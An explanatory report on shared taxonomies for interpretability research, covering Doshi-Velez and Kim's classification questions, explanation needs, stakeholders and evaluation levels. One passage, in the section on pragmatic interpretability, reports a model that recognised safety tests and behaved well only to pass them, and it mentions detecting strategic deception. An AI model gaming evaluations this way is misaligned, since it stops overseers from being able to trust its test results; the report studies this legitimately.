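# Shared taxonomies for interpretability research: classifying needs, evaluations, tasks and methods

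## What a shared taxonomy is and what it is for

Interpretability research tries to make machine learning models understandable to people. Many models that predict well, especially neural networks, compute their outputs using huge numbers of parameters that nobody can interpret as reasons. Researchers either build models simple enough to follow or develop methods for extracting explanations from models that are not. A bank may want to know why its system rejected an applicant, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model relies on something that makes no medical sense. A shared taxonomy for this research would be a common set of categories for describing each study: why someone needed an explanation, how the researchers tested it, and what kind of task and explanation the study involved.

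The case for a shared taxonomy starts from the word "interpretable", which two research teams can use for different things. Suppose one team builds a model that predicts pneumonia risk from five measurements, and another builds a model that compares each new patient with five typical patients. Both teams call their model interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, asked how to compare a model sparse in features (one that uses few inputs) with a model sparse in prototypes (one that uses few typical examples). Comparing the counts isn't enough, because a prototype, such as a typical patient's whole medical chart, can hold far more information than a feature. The counts also don't show whether either model would help a doctor.

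A year earlier, Lipton (2016) had complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term had no agreed meaning, although authors regularly used it as if it did. He challenged the popular claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are more interpretable than deep neural networks. The claim holds if "interpretable" means that we understand the training procedure and can prove that it settles on a single solution. If it means that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of inputs may be less interpretable than a compact network. And if every input must make intuitive sense, a linear model with heavily engineered inputs is not interpretable, while a network with raw inputs may be. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should first fix a specific definition.

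Most explainability papers still don't formally define what their explanations are meant to achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% gave any such definition. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An error rate of roughly one in eight makes the 11% figure imprecise, but most papers would lack a formal definition even if the true share were double.

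### The basic terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a machine-learning system, or to present it, in terms that a human understands. This definition also covers what others call explainability, and this report uses "interpretability" in that broad sense unless a source separates the two, as many do. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the words are synonyms. Practitioners also disagree, with 7 of 15 participants in the interview study *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) treating the words as interchangeable.

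An interpretability method is either a procedure that produces an explanation of a model or a model designed to be understandable. The application is the real use someone has for the explanation, such as checking a diagnosis. "Explanation" is harder to define. Doshi-Velez and Kim called a formal definition elusive, and nine years later Moshkovitz and colleagues still see no consensus on what counts as an explanation. As a working minimum, an explanation is what a person receives from the method and reads as an account of the model, such as a few weights, a highlighted image, or a set of similar cases.

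Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation can persuade people without being faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second, trained on human players' remarks, explains the strategy. The second model's explanations may be plausible but have little to do with how the first model picks its moves.

Researchers classify methods by a few standard distinctions. An explanation can be local, covering one output such as a single rejected loan application, or global, covering the model's general behaviour, such as which inputs usually lead to rejection. Interpretability can be built into the model's design, as with a short list of rules, or a post-hoc method can extract an explanation after training. Model-specific methods work on one class of model, while model-agnostic methods work on any model because they need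 only pairs of inputs and outputs. These distinctions overlap a little. The textbook page *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* points out that model-agnostic tools are used only after training, so they are always post-hoc.

Three families of method recur throughout the field, and the case of one rejected loan applicant can illustrate all three. Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. If the bank's model scores the applicant 12 points below average, an attribution method might attribute a loss of 9 points to late payments and 5 to a high debt ratio, and a gain of 2 to long-standing accounts. For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most change the output if altered. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

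A surrogate model is a simple model that approximates a complicated one. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, builds a surrogate for cases close to the one being explained. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the bank model's score for each copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results. In that formula, each extra late payment might lower the score by three points. The formula holds for applicants similar to this one but may not hold for others.

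Example-based explanations consist of cases. The bank's software might show the five past applicants whom the model represents as most similar to this one, four of whom defaulted. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment. Prototypes are also example-based explanations.

All of these explanations concern the same rejection, and it's not obvious what would make one of them the best. An applicant who wants to contest the decision and an auditor looking for discrimination across thousands of decisions would probably choose different ones. So a useful description of a study has to cover more than the technique.

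### Taxonomy, glossary, ontology

A glossary only defines terms, such as "surrogate model". A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning items to them, so that two people who read the same study should put it in the same category. An ontology adds explicit relations between the things it describes, along with constraints on those relations, in a form that software can process.

The boundaries are looser in practice. *A Survey on Knowledge Organization Systems of Research Fields* (Salatino, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) compared 45 systems for classifying research and found that some have names that no longer fit. The *UNESCO Thesaurus*, for example, now has the structure of an ontology. The survey uses "taxonomy" only for a tree, such as Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the standard vocabulary for medical literature. MeSH places bacteria under organisms, so every paper on bacteria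 also counts as a paper on organisms. The ontology version of MeSH adds links from a heading to its plain-language label and to its counterpart in an earlier edition.

A taxonomy need not be a tree. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a thesis in software engineering, also describes faceted taxonomies, which classify an item separately on several dimensions, as a clothes shop does with size and colour. Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal for interpretability is faceted. With a single tree, someone would have to decide whether to put a study of surrogate models in hospitals first under "surrogate" or "medicine", and readers searching by the other term would find related studies scattered over many branches.

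Some researchers prefer to define interpretability precisely rather than collect categories. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose that a model is interpretable to a user if the user, after translating the inputs into human terms, always reasons to the same result as the model. For example, a model might output 1, meaning "even", for a picture of a zero. The user translates the picture's features as "not a one, not red" and concludes that the digit is even, which matches the model's output. The team acknowledges that the definition has awkward consequences. Almost anything is interpretable to somebody, and interpretability comes in degrees, because the match may hold for only some inputs. A complete check would need a table with a row for every possible input, which for a ten-by-ten black-and-white image means 2^100 rows, or about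 10^30. The team therefore looks for conditions under which a much smaller set of concepts can replace the raw inputs.

Even if the whole field adopted that definition, authors would still have to report who the user was and on which inputs the match held, which are the sort of facts a taxonomy collects. A taxonomy also requires less agreement than a definition does, because researchers can differ over what interpretability is and still record in the same terms what they tested and on whom.

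### The four questions

The proposal grew out of *Why Interpretability*, a talk Doshi-Velez gave at a 2016 workshop, based on joint work with Kim. She compared the demand for interpretability with a demand for "good predictions", a phrase that is useless until someone says whether they want high average performance or, say, a test that misses very few sick patients. Each of those aims has its own measure. She argued that "interpretability" likewise covers several concrete objectives, and that each suggests its own way of testing.

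In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that evaluation in the field largely rested on "you'll know it when you see it". They granted that this was a reasonable first test, since people are the right judges of whether something makes sense to people. But it could not establish whether two interpretable models were equally interpretable, or whether a method that worked in one application would work in another. So they asked researchers to describe each piece of work by answering four questions. The four answers for a study make up its classification record. The table shows the questions beside two examples that Doshi-Velez and Kim sketched in a sentence each.

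| Question | A safe healthcare agent | Learning sparse linear models |
|---|---|---|
| How is the problem formulation incomplete? | Unknown inputs | Unknown inputs |
| At what level did the researchers evaluate? | In the application | Not given |
| Which factors of the task matter? | Local scope | Global scope |
| Which factors of the method do they explore? | Not given | Not given, though "sparse" and "linear" imply answers |

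Incompleteness is a gap in a problem's formal statement that nobody can quantify as uncertainty, such as a notion of fairness too abstract to write into code. The evaluation level records whether the test used the real task, people doing a simplified task, or a formal stand-in without people. Task factors include the user's time and expertise, and method factors include what an explanation is made of and how many pieces it has. Doshi-Velez and Kim offered the factors as hypotheses and invited others to add to and refine them.

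The table shows that an applied medical paper and a core algorithm paper share a need, which neither title would have revealed. But half of the second record is missing, because Doshi-Velez and Kim described the linear models as "evaluated at global scale", and global is a scope rather than an evaluation level. This is a small slip in a quick illustration. Still, if the people who designed the form can put an answer in the wrong box, the rules for filling it in will need as much work as the form itself.

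### Citation, comparison and meta-analysis

Doshi-Velez and Kim called a shared language essential "not only to evaluation, but also for the citation and comparison of related work". A record helps evaluation by exposing mismatches between what a team claims and what it tested. For example, a team that says its explanations help doctors diagnose should have tested them with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to diagnosis.

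Citation here means finding work that shares a need but not a technique. Researchers tend to search by technique, so people who study saliency maps read about saliency maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of preventing medical errors at the bedside and identifying inappropriate language on social media, both of which require a quick decision about one case. A team working on either problem could learn from the other's experiments on how much explanation a hurried person can absorb, but a keyword search would be unlikely to find them. Classification can also help with simpler searches, as it does in medicine. Salatino and colleagues describe a tool that expands a researcher's query with MeSH terms to give a fuller picture of the literature on a subject.

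Comparing two results requires knowing whether they address the same question. Suppose two teams disagree about whether a saliency method is faithful. One team scrambled the model's weights and checked whether the maps changed, while the other altered the highlighted pixels and checked whether the prediction changed. Both can be right. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that methods pass some faithfulness tests and fail others because the tests measure different things under one name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also says that incompatible metrics make methods hard to compare in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal representations and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Much of the benefit of a shared taxonomy here would be in ruling out mistaken comparisons. A reader with both records could see that an apparent contradiction isn't one, or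 that a head-to-head ranking of two methods has no basis.

Meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one statistical estimate, and it makes sense only if the studies are alike in the ways that affect their results. If explanations cut the errors of hurried doctors by 10% in five trials, and raised the errors of unhurried volunteers by 10% in five equally large trials, the pooled effect would be zero, which is true of neither group. With good records of how the trials differed, an analyst could pool the two sets separately or test time pressure as a moderator, a study characteristic that accounts for differences between results.

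Meta-analysis, the last of these benefits, extends Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument and is not something they claimed. The closest idea in their paper is an imagined table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, which researchers could use to predict what would suit a new problem. They expected to fill it through purpose-built repositories of tasks with human assessors, not by pooling published studies. Meta-analysis relies more heavily on the records than they did. A misfiled study wastes a few minutes of reading for someone looking for related work, but in a meta-analysis it shifts the pooled estimate, and a reader who sees only the estimate cannot detect the error.

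## Recording why an explanation is needed

The first question in the classification record is how the problem formulation is incomplete. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when something that matters is missing from the formal statement of a problem. A learning algorithm optimizes only the objective its designers wrote down, and its test scores measure only progress towards that objective. If a bank also cares about fairness but can't fully define it, its model can score well and still be unacceptably unfair, and an explanation gives someone a chance to notice this.

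On this view, people use interpretability to check for other qualities, such as fairness, privacy or reliability. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that once researchers had formalised some notions of fairness and privacy, rigorous work on them went ahead without interpretability. So a need for explanation can disappear once researchers can measure the quality directly.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

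Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty, which can be quantified. When a system estimates a missile's location by combining several sources, the estimate may be wrong, but engineers can calculate how wrong it is likely to be and reason formally about the result. Statisticians can likewise quantify the variance when a model learns from a small data set or limited sensors. Incompleteness instead produces a bias of unknown size, such as the effect of bringing domain knowledge into the choice of a model.

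The bank from the previous section could have both problems. Suppose it has lent to only 200 people under 25, of whom 20 defaulted. The default rate for that group is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 14%, and more borrowers would narrow the interval. This problem is uncertainty, and a rough test for uncertainty is whether someone can put an error bar on the problem. Suppose also that the bank's own software processed some payments late and recorded the customers as late payers. No interval calculated from those records will account for the mistake, but an explanation showing that the model relies heavily on late payments might prompt a clerk to ask where the late payments came from.

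### Five scenarios and two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate incompleteness with five scenarios, including scientific understanding and safety. In scientific understanding, a researcher wants knowledge, but nobody can completely state what knowledge is, so she asks for explanations she can turn into knowledge. In safety, engineers can't test every situation in which a complex system might fail because they can't list them all.

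The ethics scenario covers notions of fairness too abstract to encode, as well as biases that nobody thought to guard against. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, contained unintended gender bias. Mismatched objectives arise when an algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might choose treatments that control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to them.

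The last scenario is a trade-off between competing objectives, such as privacy and prediction quality. Even when both are fully specified, people may not know exactly how much of one they must give up for the other, and may have to decide case by case. This scenario fits the definition less well than the others. If both objectives are measurable, analysts can often plot the trade-off. Choosing a point on the curve is then a value judgement, and an explanation of the model may not help with it.

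The scenarios also overlap. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe an automotive engineer who studies engine data to build a better car, not to predict failures. They classify this example under mismatched objectives, but it could fit equally well under scientific understanding. Two people could easily choose different scenarios for the same study, so a scenario's name alone is a weak record of why an explanation is needed.

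Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give two conditions, either of which is enough: unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance can qualify only through validation, because its failures can kill people. Ad servers presumably qualify because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm. But if a server showed advertisements for well-paid jobs mainly to men, the consequences for women would be significant even if no advertiser complained. An entry of "no explanation needed" should therefore state which condition applies. If the condition is that unacceptable results have no significant consequences, the entry should also identify the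 people those results would affect.

### Filling in the field

Doshi-Velez and Kim's sample answer for both of their example studies was "unknown inputs". That locates a gap, but a reader can't tell whom it affects or what an explanation would change. A more usable entry takes three steps:

1. Name the decision at stake and the person who makes it.
2. Name what the formal objective leaves out of that decision.
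3. Say what an explanation would let that person detect or do.

A bank might refuse loans based on a model's prediction of whether an applicant will default within two years. The applicant, the bank and the regulator would all want an explanation of the same model, but the entries recording why they need it would differ.

| Who | Decision at stake | What the objective leaves out | What an explanation would allow |
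|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether to contest the refusal or reapply | Whether her file is correct, and what she could change | Finding a wrong entry, or choosing a change that would win approval |
| Bank | Whether to keep using the model | Whether patterns among past borrowers will last | Finding and removing an input with only an accidental link to repayment |
| Regulator | Whether to order changes to the model | Forms of discrimination that nobody has listed | Finding an input that stands in for a protected trait |

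The applicant's row contains two needs. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) describes an applicant who wrongly believes that the bank refused her because of a low salary, when her application contained transposed digits. An explanation that exposes the wrong figure lets her contest the decision. Another applicant may have a correct file and want to know how to get the loan next time. She might receive a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

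Drawing on earlier critics, Buchholz concludes that counterfactual explanations seem to suit the first need but not the second, because they ignore cause and effect outside the model. If the second applicant changes jobs to earn £45,000, she may lose the long record with one employer that had counted in her favour, and the model may refuse her again. An entry that reads only "the applicant wants to understand the refusal" would therefore omit a difference that determines whether the method works.

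Suppose one of the bank's branches once ran a promotion for doctors. Its customers repaid reliably, so the model learned to favour that branch, but the promotion has ended. The model would still score well on old data. Someone who could see that it relies on the branch code would have reason to remove the code before the bank starts losing money.

The regulator can compare refusal rates for men and women without an explanation. She needs one when she doesn't know what to compare, for example if the model uses shopping habits that correlate with ethnicity. These needs also require different tests. The regulator would learn almost nothing about whether auditors can find hidden discrimination from a study in which applicants found errors in their files.

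### Stakeholders, questions, and means and ends

Other researchers classify needs without starting from incompleteness, and most often they start from the people who need the explanation. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use the term "stakeholders' desiderata" for people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands regarding artificial systems. They complain that it is often unclear how explanation methods are supposed to satisfy these desiderata. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) had already called for empirical studies of how different frameworks serve different stakeholders.

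*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, presents a distinction from Langer and colleagues that would improve many entries. A stakeholder may want to know whether a system satisfies a desideratum, as well as wanting the system to satisfy it. For example, a construction manager who uses a tool to assess safety risks wants accurate output, but she also wants to be able to tell whether it is accurate. An explanation can help her do that even if it doesn't make the output more accurate.

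Suresh and colleagues (2021) arrange needs in a hierarchy. As *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes it, tasks, such as understanding how features influence an output, contribute to objectives, such as debugging or compliance, which contribute to goals, such as trust and understanding. This structure lets a research team keep a broad aim while committing to something it can test.

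Classifying by stakeholder shows whom to recruit for an experiment and where interests conflict, but the labels are unreliable. LIME was designed for "users", which Buchholz found could mean either the people who operate a system or the people who make decisions with its output. The inventors of counterfactual explanations named "data subjects" as their audience. In the role scheme Buchholz adopts, that term means people whose data trained the model, but the inventors probably meant people affected by its decisions. One person can also have several needs. In Buchholz's example, a loan applicant interested in machine learning wants to know both why the bank refused her and how the model works internally.

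Another approach is to record the user's question. The idea, as *How to choose an Explainability Method?* describes it, is to treat an explanation as an answer to one or more of a stakeholder's questions. Liao and colleagues (2020) compiled a bank of such questions. Researchers can collect them in people's own words, without asking a nurse or a loan officer to talk about desiderata. The questions also show when somebody doesn't need an explanation of the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2021) lists questions by stakeholder, including which data the engineers used to test a model and whether users have the right to challenge its decisions. Good documentation answers the first, and the bank's policy answers the second. However, a question doesn't record the user's purpose. The applicant with the transposed digits and the one planning to reapply would both ask, "Why did you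 refuse me?"

Buchholz's own scheme includes the purpose of an explanation. He describes an explanation method by its topic (what it explains), its stakeholder, its goal and its instrument (the technique itself). The topic and stakeholder together determine the "epistemic end", a change in what somebody believes or understands. That end can then serve a further goal, such as contesting a decision. The scheme relies on a principle from means-end epistemology that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end, so a reader can use a completed description to criticise a choice of method as well as to classify it. For example, Buchholz argues that counterfactual explanations can become unsuitable when the goal changes, even if the topic and stakeholder stay the same.

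This scheme is the most informative of the alternatives for someone filling in a record, but it can't show which techniques actually further which goals, because that takes experiments. It also has no place for what the formal objective leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim's question does better there, since an analyst who has to name the gap may discover that she could measure it. The schemes are easy to combine. The three-step entry lists the stakeholder and her decision, then the gap, then the goal. It could also quote the user's question verbatim as evidence that the need exists.

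### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan questioned whether interpretability is worth keeping as a unifying concept. According to Buchholz, she argued that terms such as interpretability and explainability lack precise definitions and hide the real goals, such as safety or non-discrimination. In her view, interpretability is at most a means to those goals, and researchers should state the goals themselves and be open to several ways of reaching them, since explanation may not be the best one.

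I think a taxonomy of needs has to concede most of this.

A regulator who suspects bias against women would learn more from comparing refusal rates than from reading explanations one at a time. So "interpretability" is never an acceptable answer to why an explanation is needed, and anyone filling in the record must be free to conclude that a direct test would work better.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, makes this sort of concession for medicine. He argues that a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes: ensuring that the model generalises and optimising the decisions clinicians make with it. He treats explanation as only one strategy for dealing with opacity. The alternatives are building interpretable models from the start and reliabilism, which broadly means relying on evidence that a model works instead of an account of how it works.

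Buchholz replies to Krishnan that her fundamental goals fit into his scheme as further ends, and that explanation still works by changing what somebody believes or understands. This is true, but it doesn't show that explanation was the right means. Incompleteness is a better reply, because people can name a goal without being able to measure all of it. The regulator can name non-discrimination as a goal and test for discrimination by sex and age, but she can't test for a form of discrimination that nobody has thought of. An auditor reading explanations might miss it too. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible, and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations do so in a given case.

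### Pragmatic and actionable interpretability

Parts of mechanistic interpretability have moved in the direction Krishnan recommended. In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team states a need in two parts. The "North Star" is the real goal, which should connect to making artificial general intelligence go well. The proxy task is one that researchers can attempt on today's models to measure progress towards that goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star.

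Their main example, which Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also used in a talk, comes from the AI company Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The three-step entry for this case would record that Anthropic had to judge whether the model was safe to release, that its tests left out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and that the intervention let researchers see some of that behaviour.

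The DeepMind team came to value such entries after doing work without them. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team measured how accurately these features reconstructed the original activity, but couldn't say what a lower error was good for. It learned more by predicting that classifiers built from the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, a prediction that turned out to be largely false. The team also warns that researchers can over-optimise a proxy task. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception.

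Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, state needs as actions. They call work actionable if its insights inform decisions that people would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of goals outside interpretability. They grade it on concreteness (how precisely the researchers specify the action) and validation (how well they have shown that it helps). For the bank, "this could inform fairer lending" would score low on both. "Remove the branch code and retrain" is concrete, and comparing losses before and after could validate it. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training, which would test Krishnan's other means as well.

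An action doesn't imply a gap in the objective, however. Orgad and colleagues count one robotics project as actionable because it estimated how each training example affected the model and discarded the harmful ones, reaching state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. The robot's performance was already measurable, so it's hard to say what was incomplete in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense. In the Anthropic case, the DeepMind team describes the intervention as primarily using the model's internals for control instead of understanding, so there may have been a need but no explanation. A record with separate fields for the gap and the action can represent both cases without labelling them "explanation needed".

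A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to stating a need in advance, arguing that it is nearly impossible to identify beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should do open-ended work. For its own exploratory projects, it recommends a fixed period of free investigation. Researchers then try to show that their findings enable something on a proxy task, which they may choose after the investigation. The record can therefore list "scientific understanding" as the need, provided that the researchers also name a prediction that could turn out false. It should also state whether they chose the need before or after seeing their results, because a need chosen afterwards is easier to satisfy.

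### Entries that nobody could check

An entry fails if no observation could show that the need was met. "Trust" and "transparency" are tempting answers because they appear in definitions of the field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects several definitions, including one that says explanations aim to make decisions trusted and easy to understand. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that explains its decisions to rejected job applicants, which demonstrates its commitment to transparency and fairness and gains their trust. But a company with a biased model could gain just as much trust by giving reassuring explanations.

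An increase in trust can be a bad result, whether researchers measure it with a questionnaire or by counting how often people follow a model's advice. Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 loans and is wrong about 10 of them. Without explanations, loan officers override 20 refusals, including 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they override only 5, including 2 of the wrong ones. Trust has gone up, but the officers now catch 2 mistakes instead of 8. A usable entry would record that officers need to tell which refusals to override and which to uphold, and judged against that need, the explanations in this example failed.

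People who give "transparency" as the reason for an explanation usually don't specify what should be understood or by whom. Publishing every weight in the bank's model would make it transparent in one sense but wouldn't help any applicant. Citing a legal duty doesn't supply the missing details either. Buchholz pointed out in 2022 that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor its draft AI Act specified precisely what people should learn from the transparency they required.

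Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence gives none, so the translation is valid and would not lower an accuracy score. The developers want to know whether the model chose the masculine form because the person was a doctor. Suppose they find a neuron that drives the masculine form and becomes active whenever the sentence mentions a doctor. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". The developers can find out which by giving the model sentences about female doctors and male nurses and seeing which ones activate the neuron.

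## Recording how the explanation was evaluated

A record has to state what an explanation should let somebody do and how the researchers checked that it did. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these checks into three levels by whether people took part and how close the task was to the real one.

### The three levels

In an application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task using the explanation. If a team builds a model to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, and the team compares their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, because more experts will agree to take part. They want researchers to include explanations written by people as a baseline, since a method's explanations might be better than none but worse than those a person would write.

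This level costs the most. Experts' time is expensive, and the team usually has to build its own experiment software, which researchers rarely share afterwards, according to *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025). A positive result is strong evidence that the explanations help with that task, but not that they would help with another one.

In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. The participants can be lay people, so the experiment is cheaper and can be larger. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they are in a hurry. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three types of experiment, which the bank's lending model can illustrate:

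- **Forced choice.** Volunteers see two explanations of the same refusal and pick the better one.
- **Forward simulation.** Volunteers see an applicant's file and an explanation, and predict what the model will decide. They score a point for predicting a refusal even if the refusal was a mistake.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** Volunteers see the file, the refusal and the explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan.

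A positive result in a forced choice supports only the claim that people prefer an explanation, while success in either kind of simulation supports the stronger claim that people learned something about how the model behaves.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researchers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and show that their method scores better on it than others do. This takes little more than computing time and can test far more explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) notes in its review of the arguments for automated tests that this wider coverage is possible because small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations.

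Unless someone has already tested a proxy on people, a good score on it doesn't show that people will understand something better. Suppose one bank model uses four inputs and another uses seven. If loan officers can predict both models' decisions equally well, the first model's sparsity doesn't help them. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider this level of evaluation most appropriate after human experiments have validated the type of model or the measure. They also accept it when a method isn't mature yet or when experiments on people would be unethical.

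Even a validated proxy can mislead. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, warn against interpreting a sparse model if small changes to the data change which inputs it uses. The bank could refit its model on a slightly different set of borrowers and get four different inputs. The new model would be just as sparse, but the four inputs a loan officer had learned from the first model would have been selected only because of which borrowers happened to be in the data.

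For a claim about faithfulness, a functionally-grounded test, which involves no people, may be the most direct one available, because people generally can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. Nauta and colleagues describe earlier work showing that some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model at all. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may well accept it as the reason the model answered "bird". Researchers can expose this mistake without volunteers by using the weight-scrambling test described earlier. The requirement for earlier human validation applies to tests used as proxies for understanding.

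### Matching the claim to the level

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that the evaluation should match the claim. They compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy. A team that claims to help with a particular application should test its method in that application, or at least with people doing a closely related task. A team that claims to have optimised a type of model for some definition of interpretability should use functionally-grounded measures.

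Researchers could make three claims about the same bank model: it uses fewer inputs than equally accurate models, people can predict its decisions, and loan officers catch more wrong refusals when they use it. Counting inputs supports only the first claim.

The rule is somewhat open to interpretation, because it lets a human-grounded experiment support a claim about an application if the task is close enough. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, are stricter about medicine. They advise against relying on lay participants and accept tests without people only for early prototypes that experts will test later.

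Doshi-Velez and Kim's two sample records show how the rule works and how easy it is to misapply. The record for the safe healthcare agent lists an evaluation in the application. Suppose the agent recommends doses and clinicians check each one. If the explanations help them catch more of the dangerous doses, the evaluation matches a claim about checking individual recommendations. It doesn't establish that the agent is safe, because the worst recommendations may be for kinds of patients the experiment didn't include.

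The record for sparse linear models lists "global scale", which is a scope, but no evaluation level. The matching rule suggests a functionally-grounded evaluation, since work of this kind usually tries to optimise a type of model. But this is only a guess, and it would be wrong for a team that had asked volunteers to predict its models' outputs.

Scope and level need separate fields because any scope can go with any level:

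| Level | Local scope | Global scope |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Loan officers decide whether to override one refusal | Auditors decide whether the model discriminates |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers predict the decision on one applicant | Volunteers say which inputs usually lead to refusal |
| Functionally-grounded | A program alters the highlighted inputs and checks whether the decision changes | A program counts the inputs the model uses |

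If one field could hold either kind of answer, someone might file the auditors' experiment under "global". A reader searching for application-grounded studies would then miss it and might conclude that nobody had tested explanations on real auditors.

### When two tasks give opposite answers

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether results on a simplified task predict results on the real one. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered, and got six wrong. It explained its answers for half of the meals with four photographs of meals it classed as similar, and for the other half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

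In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content of meals and predicted what the AI would decide, a task called forward simulation. In the second, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI.

| Result (photographs / ingredient lists) | Predicting the AI's decision | Deciding about the meal |
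|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 / 3.40 | 3.44 / 3.68 |
| Share who preferred each | 62% / 38% | 37% / 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. People deciding about the meals also caught far more of the AI's errors with photographs than with ingredient lists. This is probably the most important difference, and the simplified task missed it. They still trusted the ingredient lists more, so a designer who relied on asking them which explanation they trusted would have chosen the worse one.

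Buçinca and colleagues suggest that attention explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision from it, but when deciding about a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. In a third study, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the simplified task. This fits the suggestion, since talking may have forced them to pay attention, but eleven people are too few to confirm it.

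The differences in trust are small, and the team tested only one subject area with a simulated AI. But the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results. These results are enough to show that success in forward simulation can't substitute for success on a real decision without further evidence. They also weaken the case for the part of the matching rule that accepts a closely related task.

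The experiments are hard to classify because researchers use the terms differently. Buçinca and colleagues call the prediction task a "proxy task", whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" for tests without people. Buçinca and colleagues consider their second experiment application-grounded because its participants were the kind of people the system was meant for, even though they weren't experts. Nauta and colleagues reserve that level for domain experts in a real application. By their rule, both experiments would probably be human-grounded, and the disagreement would be within one level rather than between two.

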